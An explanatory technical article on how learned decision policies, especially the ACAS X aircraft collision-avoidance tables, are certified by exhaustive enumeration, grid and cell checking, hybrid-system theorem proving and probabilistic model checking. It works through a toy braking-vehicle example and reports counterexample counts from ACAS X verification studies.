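# Certifying learned decision policies by exhaustive simulation and formal verification

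## What is being certified, and what a certificate claims

A learned decision policy is a rule, found by optimisation or training, that picks an action in each state of a system such as an aircraft, a car or a robot. When engineers design a controller by hand, they specify what the machine should do in each kind of situation. To learn a policy, they instead specify which outcomes are good or bad, usually along with a model of how the system moves, and a computer searches for the rule that scores best. The resulting policy may perform very well, but engineers can't defend its behaviour situation by situation because they didn't choose it that way. Where a wrong action can kill people, they need another justification for using the policy.

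The word "certificate" has two meanings here, and a policy can have one kind of certificate without the other. In aviation, a certificate is permission to install and use a piece of equipment, which the authority grants largely on the basis of simulations and flight tests. In computer science, it is a precise claim about a policy, backed by a proof or a calculation, and the claim always concerns a model of the system.

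Many of the methods for producing such claims had their first serious trial on the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. It warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells them to climb or descend; some versions also advise turns. Its predecessor TCAS, which large airliners carry today, applies hand-written if-then rules to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that a change to any rule can shift the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X instead uses a table that lists a numerical penalty for each available manoeuvre in each situation, and it picks the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty. An optimiser set these penalties, so engineers did not write a rule for each situation. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners and ACAS Xu the one for unmanned aircraft.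 RTCA, an American standards body for avionics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) records. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved an equipment standard for ACAS Xa in 2020, but the aviation news outlet The Air Current reported in 2026 that the agency had not yet certified a commercial product. In February of that year, the American accident investigator, the NTSB (2026), asked the FAA to require ACAS X on all new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

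### Policy, plant and closed loop

A state describes the situation at one moment. For the part of ACAS X that gives vertical advice, the state consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time left until they lose horizontal separation. An action is something the controller can do or advise. A policy π maps each state s to an action a = π(s). The plant is the physical system under control, which here is two aircraft and at least one pilot.

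A transition model describes which states can follow a given state and action. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write it as T(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in s′ after taking action a in s. Such a model has to commit itself on awkward matters, human behaviour among them. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, assume a pilot who, on hearing a new advisory to climb or descend, starts to follow it with probability 1/6 in each second and until then flies at random. Other models contain no probabilities at all. In Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, the next state is

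x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ,

where F is the system's own motion, u the neural network in control, B a matrix that turns its output into motion, δ the time step and ε a disturbance. The disturbance may take any value in a fixed set. Every value in the set counts as possible, and none counts as likelier than another.

The policy and plant form a closed loop, in which each action changes the policy's next input state. The unsafe set U contains the states that the loop must never enter. For aircraft, U is usually the set of near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. This set is deliberately larger than the set of actual collisions, which lets simulators treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision.

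Staying out of U is also a weak criterion for success, since a car that never moves can meet it. Akinwande and colleagues therefore call a system safe only if every run also reaches a goal set. The designers of ACAS X had a similar concern about needless alerts, so they penalised each alert in the optimisation.

### A braking example

In a toy example that illustrates the distinctions, a vehicle is d cells from a wall, with d between 1 and 5, and moves at speed v, which is 0, 1 or 2. In each step the policy changes v by at most 1, and then d falls by the new v. If d reaches 0 or less, the vehicle has hit the wall. The policy has a single parameter k, which we can imagine a training run chose. When d ≤ k, the policy brakes, lowering v by 1 unless the vehicle is already stopped. Otherwise it speeds up, raising v by 1 unless v is already 2.

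Take k = 2 and start at d = 3, v = 2, or (3, 2) for short.

| Step | State (d, v) | Policy's choice | New v | New d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | speed up | 2 (already the maximum) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | brake | 1 | 0: collision |

The policy is braking when it hits the wall. Braking is the best action available at (1, 2), but it can only reduce the speed to 1, and only one cell remains. The policy should have braked one step earlier, at (3, 2), which would have led to (2, 1) and then to a stop two cells short of the wall.

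Because of this gap between the mistake and the accident, safety is hard to check one action at a time. A supervisor that vetoed only actions leading straight into the wall would approve the choice at (3, 2), then have to veto every action at (1, 2). Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, illustrate the problem with a car already travelling too fast to stop in time. They call the states from which failure is unavoidable the "losing set". In the braking example, (1, 2) is the only such state apart from the wall itself, and the k = 2 policy enters it from (3, 2), where it could still have avoided the wall.

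### Three kinds of claim

A certificate for a policy can assert any of the following.

1. No modelled case fails. From every start in a stated set, and under every transition that the model allows, the closed loop stays out of U.
2. The failure probability is at most p under a stated distribution. Someone has computed the bound from the model.
3. The failure probability is at most p with a stated confidence. Someone has inferred the bound from a finite number of sampled runs.

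Suppose the vehicle with k = 2 starts at (3, 2) in one run out of a thousand and at (4, 2) in all the others. From (4, 2) it rolls to (2, 2), brakes twice and stops one cell from the wall. From (3, 2) it crashes, so the claim that no modelled case fails is false, but the claim that the failure probability is at most 0.001 is true, and that probability can be computed exactly. A tester who knows none of this and samples 100 runs will see no crash about nine times in ten. One hundred runs without a crash support an upper bound on the failure probability of roughly 0.03 at 95 per cent confidence. "Confidence" here describes the procedure, which would yield a true bound at least 95 times in 100 if repeated many times, though any single bound might still be false.

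If the vehicle is moved to a site where half of all runs start at (3, 2), it crashes half the time, and neither probability claim covers this site. With k = 3, the vehicle stops short of the wall from both starts, however often each occurs, so a certificate that no modelled case fails would still hold. A no-failure claim is therefore preferable where it can be made, but it depends more heavily on the transition model. If the brakes slip once on a wet floor at (3, 2), so that v stays at 2, the k = 3 vehicle crashes too. A probability claim can account for a rare slip by giving it a small weight, but a no-failure claim can be made only by assuming that the slip never happens.

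Julian and Kochenderfer's method checks whether an NMAC is possible with any probability, however small. They judged that the proof would probably fail under the wide range of motion in the model they had used to optimise their policy. That model lets a pilot who has no advisory accelerate vertically by up to 10.7 feet per second squared in either direction. Their baseline proof allows only 3, and they then widened the limits to test how far it would still hold. The theorem applies to pilots who stay within the limits it assumes.

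Computed probabilities also depend on how the model represents the pilot. For an early version of ACAS X, von Essen and Giannakopoulou found that the probability of an NMAC from the worst starting state in their model was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. When they counted only the runs in which the pilot obeys every advisory at once, the highest probability was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower with the same table. Most of the larger figure therefore comes from runs in which the pilot is slow to respond. Both figures are for aircraft already on a collision course, so they are not rates per flight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) criticizes the random walk that this model uses for the intruder as implausible.

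For aircraft, the distribution behind a probability claim usually comes from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close to one another. The encounter models that preceded ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks from across the United States. Sampling from such a model is straightforward, but Katz and colleagues point out that if the probability of an NMAC is one in a billion, a reliable estimate by plain random simulation takes billions of encounters.

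### Sound, complete, open-loop, closed-loop

A method is sound if, given its model, it never calls an unsafe policy safe. Random simulation is not sound, because the runs it samples may miss one that fails. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects every policy is sound. Completeness is also desirable. A complete method, given enough time, always determines whether the property holds.

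Sound methods are often incomplete because they simplify. Suppose a checker is used to verify the k = 2 policy from two safe starts, (1, 1) and (2, 2). To save effort, it records only that d and v each lie between 1 and 2. Those ranges also admit (1, 2), from which a crash is certain, so the checker cannot certify the policy. The checker is still sound, but it has raised a false alarm. Checking the two starts separately removes the alarm. Verifiers for neural networks do much the same on a large scale. They compute sound bounds on the network's output, but these may be too loose to prove anything. As Akinwande and colleagues describe, the verifiers then recover completeness by dividing the problem into smaller pieces and bounding each one again.

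For a closed loop the object to bound is the reachable set, meaning all the states that the loop can visit from the given starts. Computing it exactly is usually out of the question, so verifiers compute an over-approximation R, a simpler set that contains it. Kresse and colleagues define a controller as certified safe, up to a given number of steps, when

R ∩ U = ∅,

that is, when even the enlarged set misses every unsafe state. If the two sets do meet, the policy may be unsafe or R may merely be too large, and a failed proof does not tell us which. More computing power will not always decide the matter. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, the exact question is undecidable, so no method can be both sound and complete for all of them.

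An open-loop property describes the policy's outputs for a set of inputs, without accounting for what happens afterwards. One example is "whenever d ≤ 2, the policy brakes". One could rigorously prove this of the k = 2 policy, but the vehicle still hits the wall from (3, 2). Researchers proved an early property of this kind for neural networks trained on an ACAS Xu table, showing that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks and hold that a guarantee of safety over time must include the dynamics.

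An open-loop proof can still establish a closed-loop guarantee if somebody has first worked out, from the plant, which property to prove. For example, "whenever d ≤ 3, the policy brakes" is also an open-loop property, but it follows from the rules of motion that any policy with this property avoids the wall from every start except (1, 2), whatever it does at d = 4 and d = 5. The only way into (1, 2) is to arrive from d = 3 at speed 2, and braking at d = 3 prevents that. Such proofs are useful in practice because, as Akinwande and colleagues observe, open-loop verification already scales to large networks, whereas the best closed-loop tools of 2026 could not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems.

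People who want to certify learned policies disagree about which of these claims is worth having and how much work it takes, and they have taken four approaches. The first is to enumerate the cases, either by keeping the policy as a finite table and checking every entry or by covering the state space with a grid and checking every cell. The second is to compute the probability of failure from a transition model or estimate it from sampled runs. The third is to prove that the network's outputs have a stated property for every input in a region. The fourth is to verify the closed loop by following sets of states through policy and plant together to show that none of them can reach U. In practice, people combine these approaches. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), for instance, takes the probabilistic approach to a neural network policy, with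 collision avoidance as its test case. Enumeration needs the least mathematics of the four, but it works only where the cases are few enough to list.

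## Checking every case: policies stored as tables, and grid sweeps

Checking every state of a finite policy leaves no untested state in the model where the policy could fail, so no one has to judge which situations are dangerous or how often they arise. The braking vehicle has 15 possible starts, one for each combination of five distances and three speeds, and running the k = 2 policy by hand from all of them takes a few minutes.

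| Starting speed | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | safe | safe | safe | crash | safe |
| v = 1 | safe | safe | crash | safe | crash |
| v = 2 | crash | safe | crash | safe | crash |

Six starts end in the wall, and a slower start isn't always safer. From four cells away, a vehicle at full speed stops in time but a stationary vehicle crashes. The stationary vehicle speeds up to (3, 1), then to (1, 2), and can't stop from there. The full-speed vehicle goes from (4, 2) to (2, 2), where the policy brakes just early enough. A tester who tried only moving vehicles at d = 2 and d = 4 would see all four runs succeed and miss the crashes at d = 3.

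With k = 3, only (1, 2) leads to a crash, and no policy could avoid a crash from there. An enumeration therefore has to separate crashes that a better policy would avoid from those that no policy could avoid. The certificate for k = 3 is then as strong as the model allows, because the policy avoids the wall from every start where that is possible.

The checker can find the crashes without simulating whole runs. Each state has exactly one successor under the policy, so 15 lookups give a complete map from states to successors, and the checker can trace the crashes backwards through it. Under k = 2, (1, 2) hits the wall, (3, 1) and (3, 2) lead to (1, 2), (4, 0) leads to (3, 1), and (5, 1) and (5, 2) lead to (3, 2). The work grows with the number of states, not the length of the runs.

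### How dynamic programming fills the ACAS X table

In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), ACAS X designers Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos argue that storing the policy as a finite table puts all the complexity of the logic in a form that authorities can standardise and certify before manufacturers install it. Updating the logic then means loading new numbers into the table, without changing the code.

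The method that fills the table, dynamic programming, works on a Markov decision process. This is a transition model together with a cost for each state and action, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let C(s, a) be the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and let Jₖ(s) be the lowest expected total cost over the next k steps. Starting from J₀(s) = 0 for every state, the optimiser computes

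Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) Jₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The quantity in brackets is the score of action a in state s, and these scores are the penalties that the ACAS X table lists.

For the braking vehicle, suppose that hitting the wall costs 1 and each step that lowers the speed costs 0.01. At (1, 2) the vehicle crashes whatever it does, so speeding up costs 1 and braking costs 1.01. At (3, 2), speeding up leads to (1, 2) and so also costs 1. Braking leads to (2, 1), where braking again stops the vehicle, for a total cost of 0.02. The optimised policy therefore brakes at (3, 2), unlike the k = 2 policy. It doesn't brake at (1, 2), because braking there adds 0.01 to the cost without preventing the crash.

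In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) describe how they built an early prototype of the ACAS X table. They set penalties of 1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), 0.01 for an alert, 0.009 for strengthening an advisory and 0.01 for reversing one, and a reward of 0.0001 for every second without an alert. They chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily", apart from making the penalty for an alert much smaller than the penalty for an NMAC.

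Their grid has 21 relative altitudes, 21 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 41 values of the time to closest approach, from 0 to 40 seconds. It also has 23 advisory states, which record the current advisory and how long the pilot will take to respond. In total there are 8.7 million states. The recursion begins at closest approach, where the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically, and computes the earlier costs from the later ones, working backward one second at a time. The calculation took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a table of 263 megabytes. Kochenderfer and colleagues remark that the possible trajectories through such a model outnumber the particles in the universe, but the recursion does not need to list them.

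The optimiser makes two approximations to fit continuous flight onto a grid. First, the model assumes that aircraft without an active advisory accelerate at random, and the optimiser replaces this continuous range of accelerations with five cases. In one case, with weight 1/3, neither aircraft accelerates. In each of the other four, with weight 1/6, one aircraft accelerates up or down at 3 feet per second squared. Second, the state resulting from each case usually lies between grid points, so the optimiser spreads its probability over the corners of the surrounding cell, giving nearer corners more weight.

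The same difficulty arises in flight, because a real encounter almost never sits exactly on a grid point. ACAS X can't average "climb" and "descend", so it averages each action's scores at the surrounding grid points and then picks the action with the best average. Suppose that lower scores are better, and that climbing scores 0 and descending scores 1 at one grid point, with the scores reversed at the next. Levelling off scores 0.4 at both. Halfway between them, climbing and descending both average 0.5, so ACAS X picks levelling off, although it isn't the best action at either point. Checking the advice at every grid point therefore doesn't cover all the advice that the table can produce.

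People can inspect such a table by plotting slices of it. In one slice of the prototype's table, where both aircraft are level, there are no alerts during the last five seconds. The model assumes that pilots take five seconds to respond, so an alert in that period would incur a penalty without preventing a collision, like braking at (1, 2). The plot also has a notch where the intruder is at nearly the same altitude but still far away. The best action there is to wait until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

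Plots can show that the logic is sensible, but neither plots nor optimality shows that it is safe. The optimiser trades collisions against alerts. If we ignore the smaller penalties, an alert is worthwhile only when it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. In one example encounter from the prototype, descending had an expected cost of 0.012, waiting 0.013 and climbing 0.020, so the system issued an instruction to descend. These figures rank the actions, but they don't show whether descending avoids an NMAC however the pilot carries it out. Checking each entry in the table therefore requires a test other than expected cost.

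### A test for each entry

The braking vehicle was tested by running its policy and checking the outcome. That isn't enough for ACAS X, because a pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more can comply in infinitely many ways. The table was also too large for a theorem prover to handle directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues report in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that it defined 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a five-dimensional state space. They first worked out where each advisory is safe, without reference to the table, and proved the result correct. A computer then compared the table's advice with those safe regions.

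Their model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed. The intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed, but the ownship, the aircraft carrying ACAS X, may change its own. When its pilot receives an advisory to climb, the ownship must accelerate upwards at a rate of at least a until it reaches the advised vertical speed w, and must not drop below w afterwards. For an initial advisory, a is a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

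The safe region follows from the weakest response that still counts as compliance. If the ownship starts with vertical speed v, below w, and the pilot reacts at once, its height gain after t seconds is at least

H(t) = vt + at²/2, until it reaches w at t = (w − v)/a, and
H(t) = wt − (w − v)²/(2a) from then on.

Every compliant flight path lies on or above this curve. Let the intruder begin at horizontal distance r and height h relative to the ownship, approach head-on at speed c and fly level. It is in the safe region for the climb advisory if, at every future time t,

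|r − ct| > 500 feet or h < H(t) − 100 feet.

A climb advisory is safe if even the slowest permitted climb puts the ownship more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the two are close horizontally. For example, two level aircraft that start 10,000 feet apart and close at 500 feet per second come within 500 feet horizontally after 19 seconds. By then an ownship that obeys "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" has gained at least 436 feet, so the advisory is safe against any intruder that starts less than 336 feet above the ownship. If the intruder starts 400 feet above, the advisory fails the test, because the slowest permitted climb would bring the ownship to nearly the same height.

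Jeannin and colleagues proved this reasoning correct in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The theorem has the form p → [α]q, which means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every possible execution of the program α. Here p means that the intruder is in the safe region of the initial advisory, and q means that there is no NMAC. The program α is a loop. In each iteration, ACAS X either keeps its advisory or switches to another whose safe region contains the intruder, the pilot picks any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft fly on. Since the loop may repeat any number of times, the theorem covers whole sequences of advisories, provided that each one is safe by itself.

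The condition "at every future time t" suits a proof but is awkward to evaluate billions of times. They therefore also derived explicit boundaries for each region, made up of parabolic and straight segments, and proved that the two descriptions agree. With these boundaries, checking all possible futures of a state takes only a few inequalities.

Two extensions make the test more realistic. While the pilot is still reacting, the model lets the ownship accelerate in the wrong direction, up to a fixed limit. When ACAS X gives no advisory, the test checks whether some advisory issued one second later would still be safe. The regions are formulas with symbols for delays and accelerations, so a new version of the table can be compared with them without a new proof.

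### What the comparison found

The first comparison used run 12, the table's twelfth version. It covered a small part of the table, 4,461,600 head-on encounters in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory. The advice failed the test in 44,306 of these states, about 1 per cent. In 11,524 of those, no advisory would have passed, as with (1, 2) in the braking example. In the other 32,782, a different advisory was provably safe. In later work, Jeannin and colleagues reserve the word "counterexample" for states of this second kind.

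Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, extended the comparison to every grid point for run 13, a version of ACAS X that looks up two tables in succession. One table has 698,819 points, covering every combination of 101 distances, 187 relative speeds and 37 angles, and the other has about 38 million. Together they give 648,591,384,375 distinct states. Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react, 97.7 per cent of these states were "safe or unresolvable" and 2.3 per cent, or 15.2 billion, were counterexamples.

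The 97.7 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes both provably safe states and unresolvable ones. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer account of the work, separates the two. Its strict test covers the roughly 196 billion states with no previous advisory. About 15 billion were counterexamples and 10 to 13 billion were unresolvable, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. In the remaining 86 per cent or so, the table's advice provably prevents an NMAC as long as both aircraft behave as the model assumes. These percentages are not probabilities of events in flight, because the grid gives a very unusual encounter the same weight as a common one, and its points lie closer together where the designers expected more danger.

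One counterexample from the first comparison shows how an advisory can create a conflict. The ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the horizontal distance between them is 4,000 feet and closing at 200 feet per second. If both aircraft keep their vertical speeds, they cross in altitude after about ten seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and the ownship passes some 560 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the ownship gains only about 70 more feet, and the aircraft are within about 30 feet of the same altitude when they meet horizontally after 20 seconds. In a similar case from run 13, Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate.

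In other counterexamples, the table gives no alert when one is needed. In one, the intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the table gives no advisory. An immediate order to descend would prevent an NMAC, but if the ownship climbs during the next second, the same order comes too late.

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples are probably less serious than these, because the strict test assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger persists. The strict test counts the mild advisory as a failure even when the second one resolves the encounter. Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a more lenient test, which an advisory passes if it is safe by itself or if a later advisory could still prevent the NMAC. They applied it to all 648 billion states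 under 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores.

| Comparison | States examined | Advice failed although a safe alternative existed |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12, head-on, first advisory followed forever | 4.46 million | 32,782 |
| Run 13, three-second delay, first advisory followed forever | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion |
| Run 13, later corrections allowed | 648.6 billion | 32 million to 899 million |

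Even the lenient count includes false alarms. The proofs show that the conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary. The lenient condition, for example, requires a single follow-up advisory that works however the pilot flies in the meantime, whereas the real system can wait and select an advisory based on what the pilot has done. The method is therefore sound at the points it checks, but not complete.

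Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, the independent verification team for ACAS X, looked back on this work in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (2017). They report that it found hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions in early versions of the system that standard simulation and testing had not identified, all in straight-line flight, the simplest case. This is the best evidence for enumeration in the ACAS X programme, but the figure counts states, and a single flaw, such as a poor timing estimate, can make millions of neighbouring states unsafe. The developers had also found the "do not climb" problem independently, through simulation.

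Simulation could overlook so many because a policy can do very well on the encounters that a simulator tends to generate and still give bad advice in many rarer states. In a million simulated head-on encounters, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's prototype had three NMACs, while TCAS had 169.

The results also ended the attempt to prove the whole system safe, since the counterexamples had already refuted that property. The team instead turned to proving safety region by region and describing where the system fell short. In later work, they checked 589,560 states in which both aircraft carried ACAS X, using a new test that also allows for intruders that accelerate. The test flagged 29,295 states, of which 3,301 produced an NMAC in simulations of the full system. In all 3,301, the aircraft were closing slowly, at 10 to 200 feet per second, so they stayed near each other for longer than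 the designers had allowed for.

### The gaps between the points

The run 13 comparison covered every grid point, but Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test and "not a verification", because it gives no guarantee for states between the points. The same limit applies to any grid sweep over a continuous policy, whether the policy is an interpolated table, a neural network or a formula, since any grid contains only finitely many of the infinitely many states.

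A bound on how fast the outcome can change closes the gaps. Let m(x) be the safety margin of the run that starts at x, for example the smallest distance between the vehicle and the wall, with negative values for a crash. Suppose there is a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L |x − y| for all starts x and y.

If neighbouring grid points are δ apart, every start is within δ/2 of a grid point, so its margin is at most Lδ/2 smaller than the margin there. A margin above Lδ/2 at every grid point therefore proves that every start between them is safe. In several dimensions, the same rule holds if |x − y| stands for the largest difference in any one coordinate.

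Suppose a car 45 metres from a wall brakes immediately at 5 metres per second squared. From speed u it stops after u²/10 metres, which leaves a margin of 45 − u²/10. For speeds up to 20 metres per second, the margin changes by at most 4 metres for each metre per second, so L = 4. A sweep over every whole-number speed from 0 to 20 finds a smallest margin of 5 metres. This is more than Lδ/2, which is 2 metres, so those 21 runs prove the car safe at every speed in the range. If the sweep tests only every fourth speed, the smallest margin is still 5 metres but Lδ/2 is 8, so the sweep can't prove the car safe even though it is.

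The number of runs in a sweep grows quickly as dimensions are added. A sweep with 100 points in each of five dimensions takes 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ runs. At a million runs per second, that takes less than three hours, but adding two more dimensions would increase it to more than three years. Halving the spacing in five dimensions multiplies the work by 32. The ACAS X comparison checked nearly a million states per second only because each check was a few inequalities. A sweep that has to simulate every encounter from start to finish will usually be much slower.

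The problem is worse for long runs, because small differences between starting states can grow. If each step of the closed loop can stretch the distance between two states by 10 per cent, 40 steps can stretch it by a factor of about 45. A bound that assumes the worst at every step therefore gives a large L, which requires either a very fine grid or a very wide margin.

The argument fails for a policy that switches between actions. Suppose the car now travels towards the wall at 20 metres per second and makes one decision each second. If the wall is 52 metres away or less, the car brakes until it stops, which takes 40 metres. Otherwise it keeps its speed for another second. From 52 metres it stops with 12 metres to spare. From 52.1 metres it carries on for 20 metres, starts braking at 32.1 metres, which is 7.9 metres too late, and hits the wall. Starting a tenth of a metre further away therefore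 changes the margin by about 20 metres. The change stays about that large for any two starts on either side of 52 metres, however close together they are, so no finite L exists.

A tester could easily overlook this. Every start between 52 and 60 metres ends in a crash, as does every start between 72 and 80, but a sweep with a spacing of 20 metres can miss them all. Starts at 52, 72 and 92 metres each leave a margin of 12 metres, because from each of them the car reaches exactly 52 metres and brakes in time. Away from the switching points, the margin changes by one metre for each metre the start moves, which suggests L = 1. Lδ/2 is then 10, which is less than the margin of 12, so the sweep appears to prove that every start is safe.

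ACAS X is a switching policy of this sort. Its interpolated scores vary continuously, but the advice changes abruptly, for example from "climb" to "descend", wherever two scores cross. Jeannin and colleagues also show an advisory that scores best in the middle of a cell but at none of its corners, as levelling off did in the earlier example, so a sweep of the corners would never test it.

### Checking cells instead of points

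One remedy is adaptive-mesh checking, which starts with large cells and tries to prove each whole cell safe in a single step. If the attempt fails, the checker splits the cell and tries again on the pieces. It stops when it has proved every piece safe, found a real failure or run out of time. Because the policy may switch actions within a cell, the checker must prove that every action the policy might choose there is safe.

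For the car that decides once per second, a checker could certify all starts from 44 to 52 metres at once, since the car always brakes immediately and has at least 4 metres to spare. It could not certify the cell from 52 to 72 metres. A run from the midpoint, 62 metres, stops 2 metres short of the wall, but this doesn't show that the rest of the cell is safe. After the cell is split in half, a run from 57 metres, the midpoint of the nearer half, crashes. The uniform sweep with 20-metre spacing missed this failure.

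Jeannin and colleagues proposed a procedure of this type for ACAS X. If one advisory scores best at every corner of a cell, it scores best throughout the cell, so the checker only has to show that the whole cell lies inside that advisory's safe region. If the best advisory differs between corners, the checker looks for any advisory that is unsafe somewhere in the cell and also scores best somewhere in it. Those two places may not overlap, so the cell is only suspect, and the checker splits it or samples it more closely. They had a way to rule out many suspect cells by solving a series of simple optimisation problems, but this was still a plan in 2015.

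The saving can be large, because fine cells are needed only near the boundary between safe and unsafe and near the surfaces where the advice changes. In five dimensions these surfaces are four-dimensional, so with 100 divisions per dimension, each passes through roughly 100⁴ = 10⁸ cells, compared with 10¹⁰ in the full grid. That is still a large number, and it grows by a factor of about 100 with each added dimension. Splitting also can't prove a policy safe if its margin shrinks to zero, because cells that touch the edge of the unsafe region remain undecided at every size, and the checker has to stop splitting them at some point.

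### What enumeration requires

Enumeration suits policies with few state variables. ACAS X had a manageable five to seven because its designers deliberately kept the state small, and even then the comparison needed a cluster. Memory on board is also limited, so engineers compressed such tables into neural networks, which have no entries to inspect. A controller trained from the outset as a small lookup circuit would still have entries to inspect.

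Checking every case also requires knowing the dynamics. To compute the successor of each of the 15 braking states, the checker needs the rule that d falls by the new v. The safe regions for ACAS X depend on equations for how two aircraft move. If the intruder turns, those regions are no longer valid, even at grid points where the advice passed every test.

Finally, the policy must be deterministic and depend only on variables that the enumeration covers. If the braking policy chose randomly between two actions at d = 3, one run from each start would not be enough, and the checker would have to follow both outcomes. Memory that the enumeration leaves out causes the same problem, which is why the ACAS X state includes the previous advisory.

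The installed system meets this condition only in part. Its sensors are noisy, so it never knows the exact state and works with a probability b(s) for each state s that the aircraft might be in. As Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe the rule, it picks the action a with the lowest value of

Σ b(s) J(s, a),

where J(s, a) is the score in the table and the sum runs over all states. Its advice is therefore a compromise between many entries, whereas the comparison with the safe regions assumed perfect knowledge and looked at one entry at a time. ACAS X also adjusts the scores in flight to take account of the ground and of other equipped aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues left those adjustments out, partly because they would have made a comparison of 648 billion states several orders of magnitude larger.

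## Computing the probability of failure from a transition model

Suppose the braking vehicle's brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing at each step, and a failure leaves its speed unchanged. From any start at which the vehicle is moving, enough brake failures in a row will cause a crash whatever the policy does, so no policy can receive a no-failure certificate for those starts.

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of a failure by accounting for every run that the transition model allows, weighted by its likelihood. Engineers can compare the result with a safety target or with the probability for a rival design. Because the method doesn't sample runs, rare failures take no more effort than common ones.

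### From a policy to a system of equations

A policy π chooses the actions that a Markov decision process leaves open, which turns the process into a Markov chain in which each state s has a single distribution over next states, T(s′ | s, π(s)). If the policy is stochastic, the chain's transition probabilities combine the policy's randomness with the plant's, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes.

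Let x(s) be the probability that a run starting in s ever enters the unsafe set U. Then

x(s) = 1 if s is in U,
x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to U,
x(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) x(s′) otherwise,

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This gives one linear equation for each state. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the open-source model checker Storm, use the same three cases for the more general problem of finding the best policy.

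Under the k = 3 policy, a vehicle that has stopped at d = 1 stays there, so the third equation would reduce to x(1, 0) = x(1, 0), which any number satisfies. The checker must therefore first search the graph of possible transitions for states in the second case and set their probability to 0.

From (4, 2), the k = 3 policy doesn't brake yet, and the vehicle moves to (2, 2). There it brakes. With probability 0.1 the brakes fail and it hits the wall. Otherwise it slows down and reaches (1, 1), where the brakes can fail again. So

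x(1, 1) = 0.1,
x(2, 2) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19,
x(4, 2) = x(2, 2) = 0.19.

The same equations give the crash probability from every start.

| Starting speed | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| v = 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.109 |
| v = 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.109 | 0.19 | 0.109 |

These numbers can separate policies that looked equally good under enumeration. With working brakes, k = 3 and k = 4 both avoid the wall from every start except (1, 2). With unreliable brakes, the k = 4 policy is much less likely to crash from (4, 2) because it brakes one step earlier. Braking there leads to (3, 1) if the brakes work and (2, 2) if they fail, so the crash probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.19, or about 0.02.

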